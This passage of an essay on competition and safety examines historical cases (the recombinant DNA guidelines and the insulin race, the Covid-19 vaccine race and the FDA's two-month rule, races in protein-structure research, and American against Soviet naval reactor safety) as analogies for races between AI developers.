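The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. According to NIH (1976), they applied to the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, describes them as stricter than the Asilomar statement. They graded laboratories from P1, close to ordinary practice, to P4, which resembled a military germ-warfare laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar had put DNA from warm-blooded animals, including primates, in the moderate category, but Stern reports that the NIH rules required a P4 laboratory for experiments with natural human DNA.

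The guidelines were not law. An agency could enforce them only on people whose research it funded (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grantees. A company spending its own money could legally ignore them, although most chose to comply.

Companies had reasons to follow the guidelines. In 1977 Congress held long hearings on bills that would have required laboratories to be licensed or banned the research pending a risk assessment, and some states and towns passed their own rules. Cohen also said that Stanford would require companies that licensed its patent to follow the guidelines. But none of the congressional bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and a 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to report their work to the government also failed. The federal government therefore had no general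 way to check whether companies were complying, so the evidence that they did is weaker than it would be if inspectors had visited.

### Three groups and one hormone

Insulin was an obvious first product. Diabetics relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, and making one pound of it took 8,000 pounds of pancreas from 23,500 animals, according to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that scientists at Asilomar already hoped bacteria could make insulin instead.

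Three groups led the race: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman's at UCSF, and Genentech, which Boyer founded with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976.

The two university groups extracted messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, from pancreas cells, turned it back into DNA and put that into bacteria. This could teach them how the natural gene worked, which interested them most as biologists. Genentech hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to build the gene from chemicals. A synthetic gene revealed less about biology but could make the same hormone.

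The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, so Genentech needed only minimal precautions and could work in a rented warehouse. This was one reason it chose to use synthetic DNA. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". But synthetic DNA also had technical advantages by then, because Itakura had cut the time to make a gene from years to weeks.

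The strictest rules were meant for natural animal DNA because it might contain hidden viruses, which a gene that chemists had assembled in a known sequence could not, so using a synthetic gene was not simply exploiting a loophole. Competition and regulation together pushed a company towards a method that avoided the main danger. But the method did not remove every danger discussed at Asilomar, where one working group had also worried that a transferred gene might make bacteria produce something toxic. Bacteria that escaped and made a hormone in somebody's gut would be equally worrying whether the gene was natural or synthetic.

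The rules hindered the Harvard group much more. By the summer of 1978 it had made rat insulin in bacteria and wanted to try the human gene. Gilbert and three colleagues had to go to Porton Down, a military research centre in England, where they could use a high-containment laboratory for one month. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip. Something had contaminated their genetic material during the preparations, and they found out only after a lot of work, when it was too late to start again, as they could have done at home.

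The drug company Eli Lilly arranged for Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, to work at its site in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, but his material was contaminated on the journey. On 24 August 1978 Genentech's team made human insulin in bacteria, and Lilly signed a contract with the company soon afterwards.

Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. Stern gives more credit to Genentech's focus on a single product, since university laboratories also had to train students and answer scientific questions. He thinks Ullrich would have lost even if his experiments in France had worked, while Gilbert might have finished at about the same time as Genentech. The rules made Genentech's closest rival much less likely to win, though they probably did not decide the race.

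Regulation also lagged behind Lilly, which started work on manufacturing insulin before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial production, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

### An uncertified plasmid

UCSF had seemed to be winning in 1977, when it announced that it had put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. That autumn it emerged that the group had broken the NIH rules during the work.

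NIH had to approve and then certify a new vector before anyone could use it. In January 1977 Ullrich began using a plasmid called pBR322, which NIH had approved but not yet certified. He may have thought that approval was enough. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February. Stern says that work stopped when Rutter heard about the problem, but Yi says that the scientists kept working with the bacteria after 4 February and showed that some of them carried insulin sequences. The group eventually destroyed the bacteria. In April NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, and the group repeated the experiment with it and published the results.

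The group had contacted NIH informally but did not mention the earlier attempt in its paper or at its press conference. Rumours eventually led the university to investigate. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists wondered how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The published work would have been finished only three weeks after pMB9 was certified, and some people suspected that the group had not done it as described.

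The group knew that Harvard had better source material, so competition is a plausible motive, but none of these accounts quotes anyone at UCSF giving it as a reason. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, described intense rivalry among the young scientists and wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". That suggests a culture in which mistakes were likely, but it doesn't show that Ullrich's was deliberate, though the silence afterwards is harder to excuse.

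As far as anyone knows, the breach was not dangerous, and NIH certified pBR322 in July. The group lost its first set of bacteria and about two months, and its ability to patent its results was in doubt, but it still published before Harvard.

The rule constrained the laboratory somewhat even though nobody was watching it. Fredrickson observes that scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing full evidence that others can check. UCSF could not publish an experiment with an uncertified plasmid without revealing that it had used one. Competition for credit therefore worked as a weak form of verification. The secret Soviet weapons laboratories had no equivalent, and it would work less well on a company that preferred to keep its methods secret.

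### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH issued looser guidelines at the end of December 1978 and kept loosening them for more than three years. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of the research. It lowered precautions further that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments from the guidelines.

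There was good evidence for much of this. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Biologists had also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and other higher organisms. Animal cells cut these stretches out of the working copy of a gene, but bacteria cannot. Natural animal DNA would therefore usually fail to make a working protein in bacteria, which made accidents with random pieces less worrying. Still, NIH did not propose a plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979, after the rules had first been relaxed.

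Cohen lobbied against legislation while Stanford was seeking a patent on his work, and Yi thinks a wider political push for deregulation and private ownership contributed to the looser guidelines. The 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the committees that oversaw safety at research institutions. That year, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped run Asilomar, joined Allan Campbell in proposing to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish the penalties for breaking them.

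The pattern of changes suggests that NIH relaxed its rules because of the evidence, and that pressure affected how quickly it did so. It relaxed them first for the strain that scientists understood best. Its advisory committee gained 14 new members at the end of 1978, six of whom were not biologists. The committee did not give the lobbyists everything they wanted. In February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version of the rules that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of some experiments.

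Johnson reports that a few months later the committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the 1972 convention already covered this. The Soviet Union was using genetic engineering to develop such weapons at the time.

### A small field with one main funder

The 1974 halt held, and most scientists seem to have followed the rules that replaced it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The people who mattered could fit in one room, read the same journals and met several times a year. One man chose whom to invite to the conference. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the participants an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely without the public. The participants never formally discussed it.

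Most American laboratories in the field also depended on federal money, much of it from NIH. A scientist who broke the rules risked losing that funding, and knew that rivals faced the same risk. AI companies that pause voluntarily have no common funder that could enforce the pause. Even in biology, federal leverage was weakening by 1978, when Genentech, Biogen and Lilly were paying for the work on human insulin.

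The danger also turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines as director of NIH, wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. He thought it unfair to judge the conference by this, since nobody there could have known. But it leaves open whether scientists and companies would have kept to strict limits for long. NIH was loosening the rules within months of Genentech's success, before there was a large industry that would have lost money by obeying them. If the experiments had been dangerous, the rules would have had to stay in place while that industry grew, and the UCSF affair suggests that some laboratories would have broken them.

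Some of the scientists regretted the episode. The magazine Distillations quotes Watson calling the halt "a silly emotional response", and Berg telling a senator in 1977 that it had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues. They had asked for a short pause in a few experiments and got years of hearings, protests and bills in Congress. Scientists who later discovered a danger in their own work could easily have concluded that keeping quiet was safer.

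## The Covid-19 vaccine race of 2020

When Genentech made human insulin in 1978, a company spending its own money could legally ignore the safety guidelines. In 2020 no company could sell a Covid-19 vaccine in the United States without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies and governments were under intense pressure to hurry, because they were competing for profit and prestige and the disease was killing thousands of people a day. The United States still waited for the results of very large trials before giving vaccines to the public, while Russia and China started using theirs before such trials had finished.

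### How development sped up

Developers normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. In Phase 1, they look for side effects in healthy volunteers, usually fewer than 100. In Phase 2, they test the vaccine on up to a few hundred people. In Phase 3, which can involve thousands, they compare people who get the vaccine with others who get a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it.

Companies usually run these phases largely one after another. Two vaccine companies told GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, that they do this partly to limit their financial risk, since the later phases cost the most and the earlier ones show whether to continue (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). Some of the usual delay therefore protects the company's money rather than the volunteers, and a government willing to risk its own money could remove that delay.

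The US government did this through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments announced on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. The programme backed six vaccines based on three technologies, in case one technology failed. The first two vaccines used messenger RNA to make the body's cells produce a coronavirus protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. No regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine or drug before the pandemic, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*.

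The companies overlapped steps that they would normally have taken one after another. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company reviewed its phase 2 data and prepared for phase 3 in three weeks, although the review alone might normally have taken six months. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, even though the doses would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed.

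The companies did relax some precautions. At least half began testing their vaccines on people before finishing certain animal studies. They relied on results from similar vaccines, or ran those studies at the same time. One company didn't take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed. But all six tried their vaccines on a small number of people before starting large trials.

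### Paying for caution in advance

A company in a race normally expects to lose sales by waiting. The government's contracts, which GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) describes, removed much of that cost. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion from Pfizer, which was working with the German company BioNTech. It would pay only after the FDA authorised or licensed the vaccine. Pfizer would earn nothing from this contract if it finished early with a vaccine that the FDA rejected, and it would keep the order even if another company finished first.

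Moderna, a smaller company, got its money sooner. The government gave Moderna $430 million in April for trials and other development. In August the government added a $1.2 billion contract for 100 million doses, to be paid in stages even if the FDA had not yet authorised the vaccine. The other four companies also received staged payments.

The contracts still rewarded speed. Moderna would earn an extra $3 a dose, or $300 million in all, if the FDA authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021. The government could end its agreement with AstraZeneca if the FDA stopped the company's trials for too long. But Moderna's deadline left enough time for a full trial, and the company met it six weeks early.

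The vaccine race could also have several winners, whereas the AI companies in Gan's model compete for a single prize. The government had ordered at least 100 million doses from each of six companies, and factories were so scarce that no company could have supplied the whole market alone. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines.

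### What the large trials found

Pfizer and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July 2020. Each volunteer received two injections of either vaccine or placebo, and the researchers then counted how many people in each group fell ill with Covid-19.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| Cases among vaccinated people | 8 | 11 |
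| Cases among people given placebo | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 95% interval for efficacy | 90.3 to 97.6% | 89.3 to 96.8% |
| US emergency authorisation | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

Efficacy measures how much the vaccine reduces the rate of illness:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with vaccine / rate of illness with placebo)

Moderna's trial recorded 3.3 Covid-19 cases per 1,000 people per year in the vaccine group and 56.5 in the placebo group, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 3.3/56.5, or about 94 per cent.

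The trials had to be large because few participants caught the disease during the trial period. Even in Pfizer's placebo group, fewer than one person in a hundred counted as a case. Pfizer raised its target from 30,000 participants to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. The extra participants provided better evidence about side effects, but they also made cases accumulate faster, so this precaution, unlike those in most race models, probably helped the company finish sooner.

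### Pressure before the election

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and there was reason to doubt that the FDA would resist pressure from him. In August he accused it of deliberately holding up treatments such as convalescent plasma, which comes from the blood of recovered patients. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, despite little evidence that it worked. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, badly overstated that evidence at a White House press conference and later apologised.

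On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies published a joint pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, notes that seven drug company chiefs had written an open letter about political considerations the week before. Michigan Public (2020) reports that the pledge was meant to reassure the public, and quotes Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, on "increasing public concerns".

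The pledge carried no penalties and required little beyond what the FDA was likely to demand anyway. It was valuable because the companies publicly rejected a shortcut before anyone had offered it, and each knew that its main rivals had done the same. Breaking the pledge would also have been hard to hide, because the FDA planned to discuss each vaccine's data at a public meeting before authorising it.

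The companies did accept delays for safety that autumn. AstraZeneca, then one of the leaders, paused its trials in September after a British volunteer fell seriously ill, and its American trial did not resume until late October.

### The two-month rule

An emergency use authorisation lets people use an unlicensed product if the FDA judges that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency had already decided in June that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), published on 6 October, set further conditions. The most important was that companies should follow phase 3 participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. The agency also wanted enough severe cases in the placebo group, generally five or more, to check that the vaccine did not make later infections worse.

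Krause and Gruber (2020), two officials in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months would leave some time to notice and study them. Two months would also help show whether protection lasted, because some antibodies peak two to four weeks after vaccination, and a vaccine whose protection soon faded could look excellent in early data.

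The two-month minimum was already a compromise. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency list. Krause and Gruber acknowledged that the new technologies might justify a longer wait. The officials accepted a shorter one because of the urgency, but they chose the minimum before they knew the results.

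The White House held up the guidance for weeks. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel, later reconstructed the dispute from emails and interviews. The FDA sent its draft to the health department and the White House in September. The president's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and other officials objected to the two months of follow-up, which would push any authorisation past the election. One senior official said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for it, according to The Pantagraph's *White House blocks FDA guidelines that would slow virus vaccine approval*. Trump publicly called the guidance a political move and said the White House might not approve it.

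On 6 October the FDA published the two-month condition online in briefing papers for its outside advisers. Hahn had told the White House beforehand but had not asked for permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved. Trump complained on Twitter about "another political hit job". Much of this account comes from Hahn, who had reason to present himself well, but news reports and Trump's remarks at the time support the main points.

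The FDA's power was less secure than it looked. The guidance was not legally binding, and according to The New York Times, a 2019 executive order helped give the White House the authority to intervene in such documents. The president could also have dismissed Hahn. Axios' *Science is winning over politics on coronavirus vaccines* (2020) quotes an official saying that Hahn had knowingly risked his job.

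The companies made it easier for Hahn to take that risk. PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, publicly supported the FDA's efforts to clarify its guidance. Fierce Pharma reported that Moderna's chief executive had already said the company would wait until at least late November to meet the two-month standard. Bourla said Pfizer had never discussed the guidelines with the White House and never would. If either company had asked for an exception, the White House would have had a much stronger case.

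### Russia and China go first

Russia registered its vaccine on 11 August 2020 and named it Sputnik V, after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space in 1957. The developers had tested it on only 76 people. At the rate of illness in Pfizer's placebo group, 76 unvaccinated people would have had, on average, less than one case between them. The developers could therefore tell whether people produced antibodies and whether severe reactions were common, but not whether the vaccine prevented disease.

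China approved three vaccines for emergency use in some groups while their large trials were still running. BGR points out that the Chinese companies, unlike the Russian developers, had already published results from their early trials. China's approach was still risky, but outside scientists could examine some of the evidence for it.

The vaccine that Russia registered early seems to have worked. In February 2021 its developers reported 91.6 per cent efficacy in an interim analysis of about 20,000 people, although some outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. But registering early gained Russia very little time, because it still had to manufacture the doses. Mass vaccination began in Moscow on 5 December 2020, only nine days before the first Americans outside trials were vaccinated.

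### Why Western companies and regulators waited

The FDA already existed, had experienced staff and could keep a vaccine off the American market. It also applied the same conditions to every company, so Moderna could wait for two months of data without fearing that Pfizer would sell an untested vaccine in the meantime. Russia's registration of Sputnik V did not change this, because the vaccine would have needed the same evidence to enter the American market. Other Western regulators also relied on large trials. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did, but used evidence from the same trial.

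The institute that developed Sputnik V belonged to Russia's health ministry, which also registered the vaccine, so the government was judging a product it wanted to gain prestige from.

Public trust also had commercial value. A vaccine is useful only if healthy people agree to take it, and someone who became ill afterwards would know which company had made it. Some race models include this kind of market incentive for safety. It was weaker than usual for the first orders, which the government had already placed, but the companies wanted further orders and most had other medicines to sell. The purchase contracts complemented this incentive by letting companies protect their reputations without giving up the sale.

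Fear of lawsuits probably mattered much less. Under American emergency law, people who believed a Covid-19 vaccine had injured them could not sue the manufacturer in most circumstances.

The plasma decision shows that a regulator's veto was not enough by itself. The same commissioner had given way to the same president six weeks earlier. A mistake with a vaccine could do more harm, because millions of healthy people would take it, whereas plasma was a treatment for people who were already ill. With the vaccines, the FDA also had a written standard and the public support of the companies it regulated.

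The two-month rule is better evidence than the recombinant DNA pause that control can survive competition. The pause held back fairly little research, while the rule delayed products worth billions of dollars and the president opposed it. But the strongest pressure to break the rule came from the election, and commercial rivals resisted that pressure together. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of what they would have done if each could have won the whole market by moving first.

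### The cost of waiting

The precautions may also have caused deaths by delaying the vaccines. The United States had recorded 449,020 deaths from Covid-19 by 5 February 2021 and more than 545,000 by 27 March, an increase of over 13,000 a week. If the vaccines worked, each week of delay left people unprotected, including those in the most danger, to whom the first doses largely went. A regulator may also be too cautious because it is more likely to be blamed for a harmful vaccine than for deaths that an earlier one would have prevented.

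The two-month rule probably delayed the vaccine by weeks, not months. Pfizer had the required follow-up by mid-November, and by then its main analysis included only 170 people who had fallen ill. Without the rule, the company could have applied with fewer cases, but it would still have had to wait for some. It applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks later.

Skipping the large trials, as Russia did, would in theory have saved much more time, but in August nobody knew which of the six American-backed vaccines worked, and few doses existed. Even by the end of January 2021, the companies had released only 63.7 million doses. An earlier start would have helped the people who received the first doses, but most Americans would still have had to wait for factories to make more.

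Some critics proposed a faster test, in which researchers would vaccinate young, healthy volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Researchers would have needed far fewer people than in a trial that waited for natural infections, but they would have learned less about side effects and about protection in the old and the sick.

Even the large trials missed rare harms. In the first weeks of vaccination, American health officials found 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, the roughly 43,000 doses given in its trial would have caused about half a case on average. A few more months of follow-up would not have helped, because most of these reactions happened within 15 minutes of the injection. The FDA found them by continuing to collect reports after authorisation, and then warned people allergic to the ingredients not to take the vaccine.

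## Two measured comparisons: protein structures and naval reactors

The vaccine companies competed and still waited for two months of safety data, but we don't know whether they would have been more careful without rivals. The earlier histories have the same problem. For example, UCSF used an uncertified plasmid while racing Harvard, but a laboratory with no rival might have made the same mistake. To separate competition from other causes, we need to compare people who did similar work under different conditions.

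Some scientists who determine protein structures race to publish, while others do the same work with little to gain from being first. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies both hurried to build nuclear submarines, but their reactors had very different accident records.

### Measuring a race to solve a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which can help other scientists design drugs. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. They can improve the model by spending longer on the crystal or the fitting, but another team may publish first. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, reports that papers from second-place teams are nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and get 21 per cent fewer citations.

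Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the effect of this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds nearly all the structures scientists have solved. Its records allowed them to measure four things:

- A protein's promise is how often they would expect other scientists to cite its structure. They predicted this from facts known before anyone solved it, such as its species, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it.
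- Two teams were in a race if they were working on nearly identical proteins and the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.
- Speed is the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure.
- Quality combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data that the scientists had set aside for testing, and the share of the protein with implausible bond angles.

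The archive's software calculates or checks the quality scores, so scientists can't exaggerate them. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy calls this a key strength of the data. The other measures are rougher. The predictions explain only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, and the measure of speed leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step.

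### Did competition lower the quality?

Hill and Stein first looked at 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. They compared very promising proteins, at the 90th percentile, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race (roughly 10 per cent against 6). Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner than those of unpromising proteins, which typically took 1.8 years, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

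The quality gap might arise because promising proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth, though promising proteins could still be harder in ways the data don't show. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't explain most of it.

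Structural genomics groups provide a better test. Governments funded many of these groups to solve the structures of a wide range of proteins for others to use. The groups published papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about being first. If the structures of promising proteins are lower in quality only because those proteins are difficult, quality should fall just as much in these groups.

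It fell much less. For the same comparison between promising and unpromising proteins, the regression gives:

effect of competition = fall in ordinary laboratories − fall in structural genomics groups

0.39 = 0.65 − 0.26 standard deviations

By this estimate, competition accounts for about 60 per cent of the gap. It also made ordinary laboratories finish promising proteins about four months sooner than they otherwise would have. The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones. For the least promising proteins, the two kinds of laboratory produced work of similar quality, which suggests that the structural genomics groups were not simply more skilled.

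Hill and Stein consider 0.39 a conservative estimate, because the structural genomics groups may have felt some competition too. But it could be too high if those groups picked the easier proteins among the promising ones. They tended to work on smaller, simpler proteins, although adjusting for size hardly changed the result.

A more direct test found that structures from actual races were barely worse than others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hill and Stein argue that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of the pressure they feel. To get around this, they used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species. The results again suggested that competition lowers quality, but this method assumes that structures of human proteins differ in quality from those of other species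 only because of competition.

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment, though it measured what scientists said they would do. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly told some that another team was very probably doing similar work, and others that probably nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of the checks they would do before submitting the paper. Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in most of the other fields they surveyed, where they put the same questions to thousands of scientists.

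The scientists planned to cut their time by about a third but their checks by very little. They may have expected to save most of the time by working harder or putting other projects aside, which would be a benefit of competition. But the survey could understate the harm, since people may not like to admit they would skip checks.

### The cost of rushing, and an old rule against it

Other scientists later produced improved versions that closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but the best version arrived on average about four years after the first. A scientist who wants a sharper structure usually has to start again with a new crystal, so two teams do work that one could have done properly.

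Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The low figure is based on about 19,000 repeats at $80,000 each, and the high one on about 55,000 at $160,000. The high figure includes repeats that did not improve the quality, so the true cost is probably nearer the low end. Even the low figure is half the roughly $3 billion cost of the Human Genome Project. Neither figure includes the cost of delays to other research. By one published standard, about 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too blurred for designing drugs.

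Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition, which probably makes scientists work harder and may draw the most able people into research. But competition can also make scientists secretive and crowd too many of them into the same problems. Hill and Stein suggest journals could reduce the pressure by treating a paper that comes second the same as one that comes first, as some have promised to do.

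Structural biologists once had a stronger remedy. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it alone to solve the structure. Rivals could still race through the uncertain early stage, where extra teams improve the chance of success, and the winner could then take its time. Only the scientists themselves enforced this custom, which, like the pause in recombinant DNA research, depended on a small community. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, the custom broke down, and scientists began to hide what they were working on.

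The study suggests that competition could make AI developers less careful even if none of them deliberately broke a rule. Even the fairly modest rewards for coming first in structural biology made scientists rush. But the biologists had no safety limits to obey, and a poor-quality protein structure is not dangerous, so we can't infer from the study whether developers would ignore a limit meant to prevent a disaster. No score for AI safety is as reliable as the archive's scores for proteins, so developers could cut safety work without outsiders noticing, and it might be too late to fix the problems afterward.

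### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy set up a nuclear power branch in August 1948 under Hyman Rickover, then a captain, who led the programme for more than 33 years. Its submarine USS *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. By then, in less than seven years, Rickover's staff had developed new materials, built a full-sized reactor on land and trained a crew, so their caution did not make the programme slow.

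The official history by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) describes a very centralised system. One small headquarters makes all the major technical decisions about design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training. Its representatives watch the work at laboratories, shipyards and the main contractors. New operators spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor before they go to sea. Headquarters examines officers before they qualify as engineering officers, and gives future commanding officers an advanced course.

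Rickover wanted operators to understand why a reactor behaved as it did and to know which procedure to follow. He also wanted to be able to name the person responsible for any failure. He said responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual".

Much of this was planned control, since the first crew started training in July 1952, well before *Nautilus* put to sea. By the end of 2024 the programme had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for a year). At the programme's 75th anniversary, Jill Hruby, then head of its parent agency, said none of its members had ever exceeded the federal limits on radiation exposure.

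### K-19 and the Soviet record

On 4 July 1961 the K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, was on exercise in the North Atlantic when a cooling pipe in one of its two reactors began to leak. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, reconstructed the accident from Russian and Western sources. The captain continued at full speed after the first report that pressure was falling. The reactor then shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and without enough cooling water the fuel reached about 800 °C.

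Some accounts say the builders left out an emergency cooling system because installing it would have delayed the submarine. Another says the submarine had one, but it failed. The crew made a replacement from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment, including the weapons systems. Teams of three took turns welding in the reactor compartment for five to ten minutes at a time, protected only by gas masks and raincoats. They stopped the fuel from getting hotter, but seven of them died of radiation sickness within days, according to a Russian source.

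The crack probably dated from a test before the submarine entered service, when faulty gauges let the pressure rise to about 400 atmospheres, twice what the reactor was designed for. The captain, who ran the test, did not report it. So even if the builders rushed, haste was only one of several causes.

Ølgaard collected reports of 61 incidents on nuclear ships, almost all of them naval, and discarded those he found unreliable or had counted elsewhere. The rest give these totals up to the mid-1990s:

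| | US, British and French navies | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 4,100 | 7,700 |
| All accidents and incidents | 6 | 35 |
| Severe accidents | 3 | 20 |
| Reactor accidents | 0 | 16 |
| Reactor accidents per 1,000 reactor-years | 0 | 2.1 |

The American submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion* sank in 1963 and 1968, but Ølgaard does not blame their reactors. Another American submarine had a small coolant leak that its crew repaired at sea, and he does not count this as a reactor accident.

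Nine of the 16 Soviet reactor accidents involved a loss of coolant or cooling. In another five, a reactor that was shut down for refuelling, maintenance or testing started an uncontrolled chain reaction. Ølgaard has few details of the other two.

Luck does not plausibly explain the difference. At the Soviet rate, the Western navies would have had 8 or 9 reactor accidents in 4,100 reactor-years. If such accidents happen independently, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 5,000.

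### Did the Americans hide their accidents?

Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may simply have been better at avoiding publicity. The Soviet navy was not very open either. When the environmental group Bellona (2003) asked the Russian navy, its successor, about past accidents, the head of the navy admitted only the one on K-19.

But outsiders learned about Soviet accidents despite the secrecy. *Meltdown at Sea*, an article in the CIA's files, cites US Navy reports of at least 12 major ones. Reactors that the Soviet Union dumped at sea or left in damaged submarines also provided physical evidence, and Ølgaard could match most of them to accidents on his list. The United States could more easily have concealed minor faults than eight or nine serious reactor accidents, which would have injured sailors and left submarines needing major repairs. Still, most of the evidence about American safety since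 1994 comes from the programme and its parent agency.

### Money, factories and design

The Soviet Union may have spent less on each reactor. Ølgaard gives no figures for spending, but he estimates that the country built more nuclear vessels than all others combined, most of them with two reactors. It could evidently afford a large fleet, though perhaps only by economising on safety and training. Britain and France, which were also poorer than the United States, had no reactor accidents. But they had only 500 reactor-years between them, and even at the Soviet rate they would have had only about one accident, so we can conclude little from their record.

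Lack of money can endanger reactors even without a race. Ølgaard cites Western media reports that, after the Cold War, a power company near Murmansk cut off electricity to a naval base that had not paid its bill. A submarine there needed the electricity to cool its reactor, and soldiers forced the company's staff at gunpoint to restore it.

Poor manufacturing contributed to some accidents. K-19's gauges failed, as did the valves that should have stopped an earlier leak on another submarine, K-8. But Ølgaard attributes all five uncontrolled chain reactions to human error and a lack of operating instruments. Better factories could have supplied the instruments but would not have corrected the mistakes. A 1961 accident at a US Army reactor in Idaho, outside Rickover's programme, also suggests that good factories were not enough. An uncontrolled chain reaction there killed three people.

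The two navies also differed in how much they used reactors cooled with liquid metal instead of water. The United States used one in a single submarine, USS *Seawolf*, and chose water-cooled reactors for all later ships. The Soviet Union used them in more submarines, which had four of its nine cooling accidents. One of these accidents melted part of K-27's core in 1968. What is Nuclear's *The fatal meltdown at sea aboard the lead-bismuth cooled Soviet submarine K-27* recommends oxygen sensors, constant purification of the metal and instructions for abnormal conditions, among other precautions. Even without these four accidents, the Soviet rate would be far above the Western one. The other five happened in early submarines and in the first nuclear icebreaker, *Lenin*.

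Competition partly shaped the designs. The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017) argues that the Soviet navy traded safety for performance in its first nuclear submarines, begun after the United States launched *Nautilus*. The effects of Rickover's control over design and his willingness to abandon a poor design are therefore hard to separate from the advantage of being ahead. The race models predict that a follower will take more risks than a leader, so they could explain the Soviet record even if both navies had been equally well organised.

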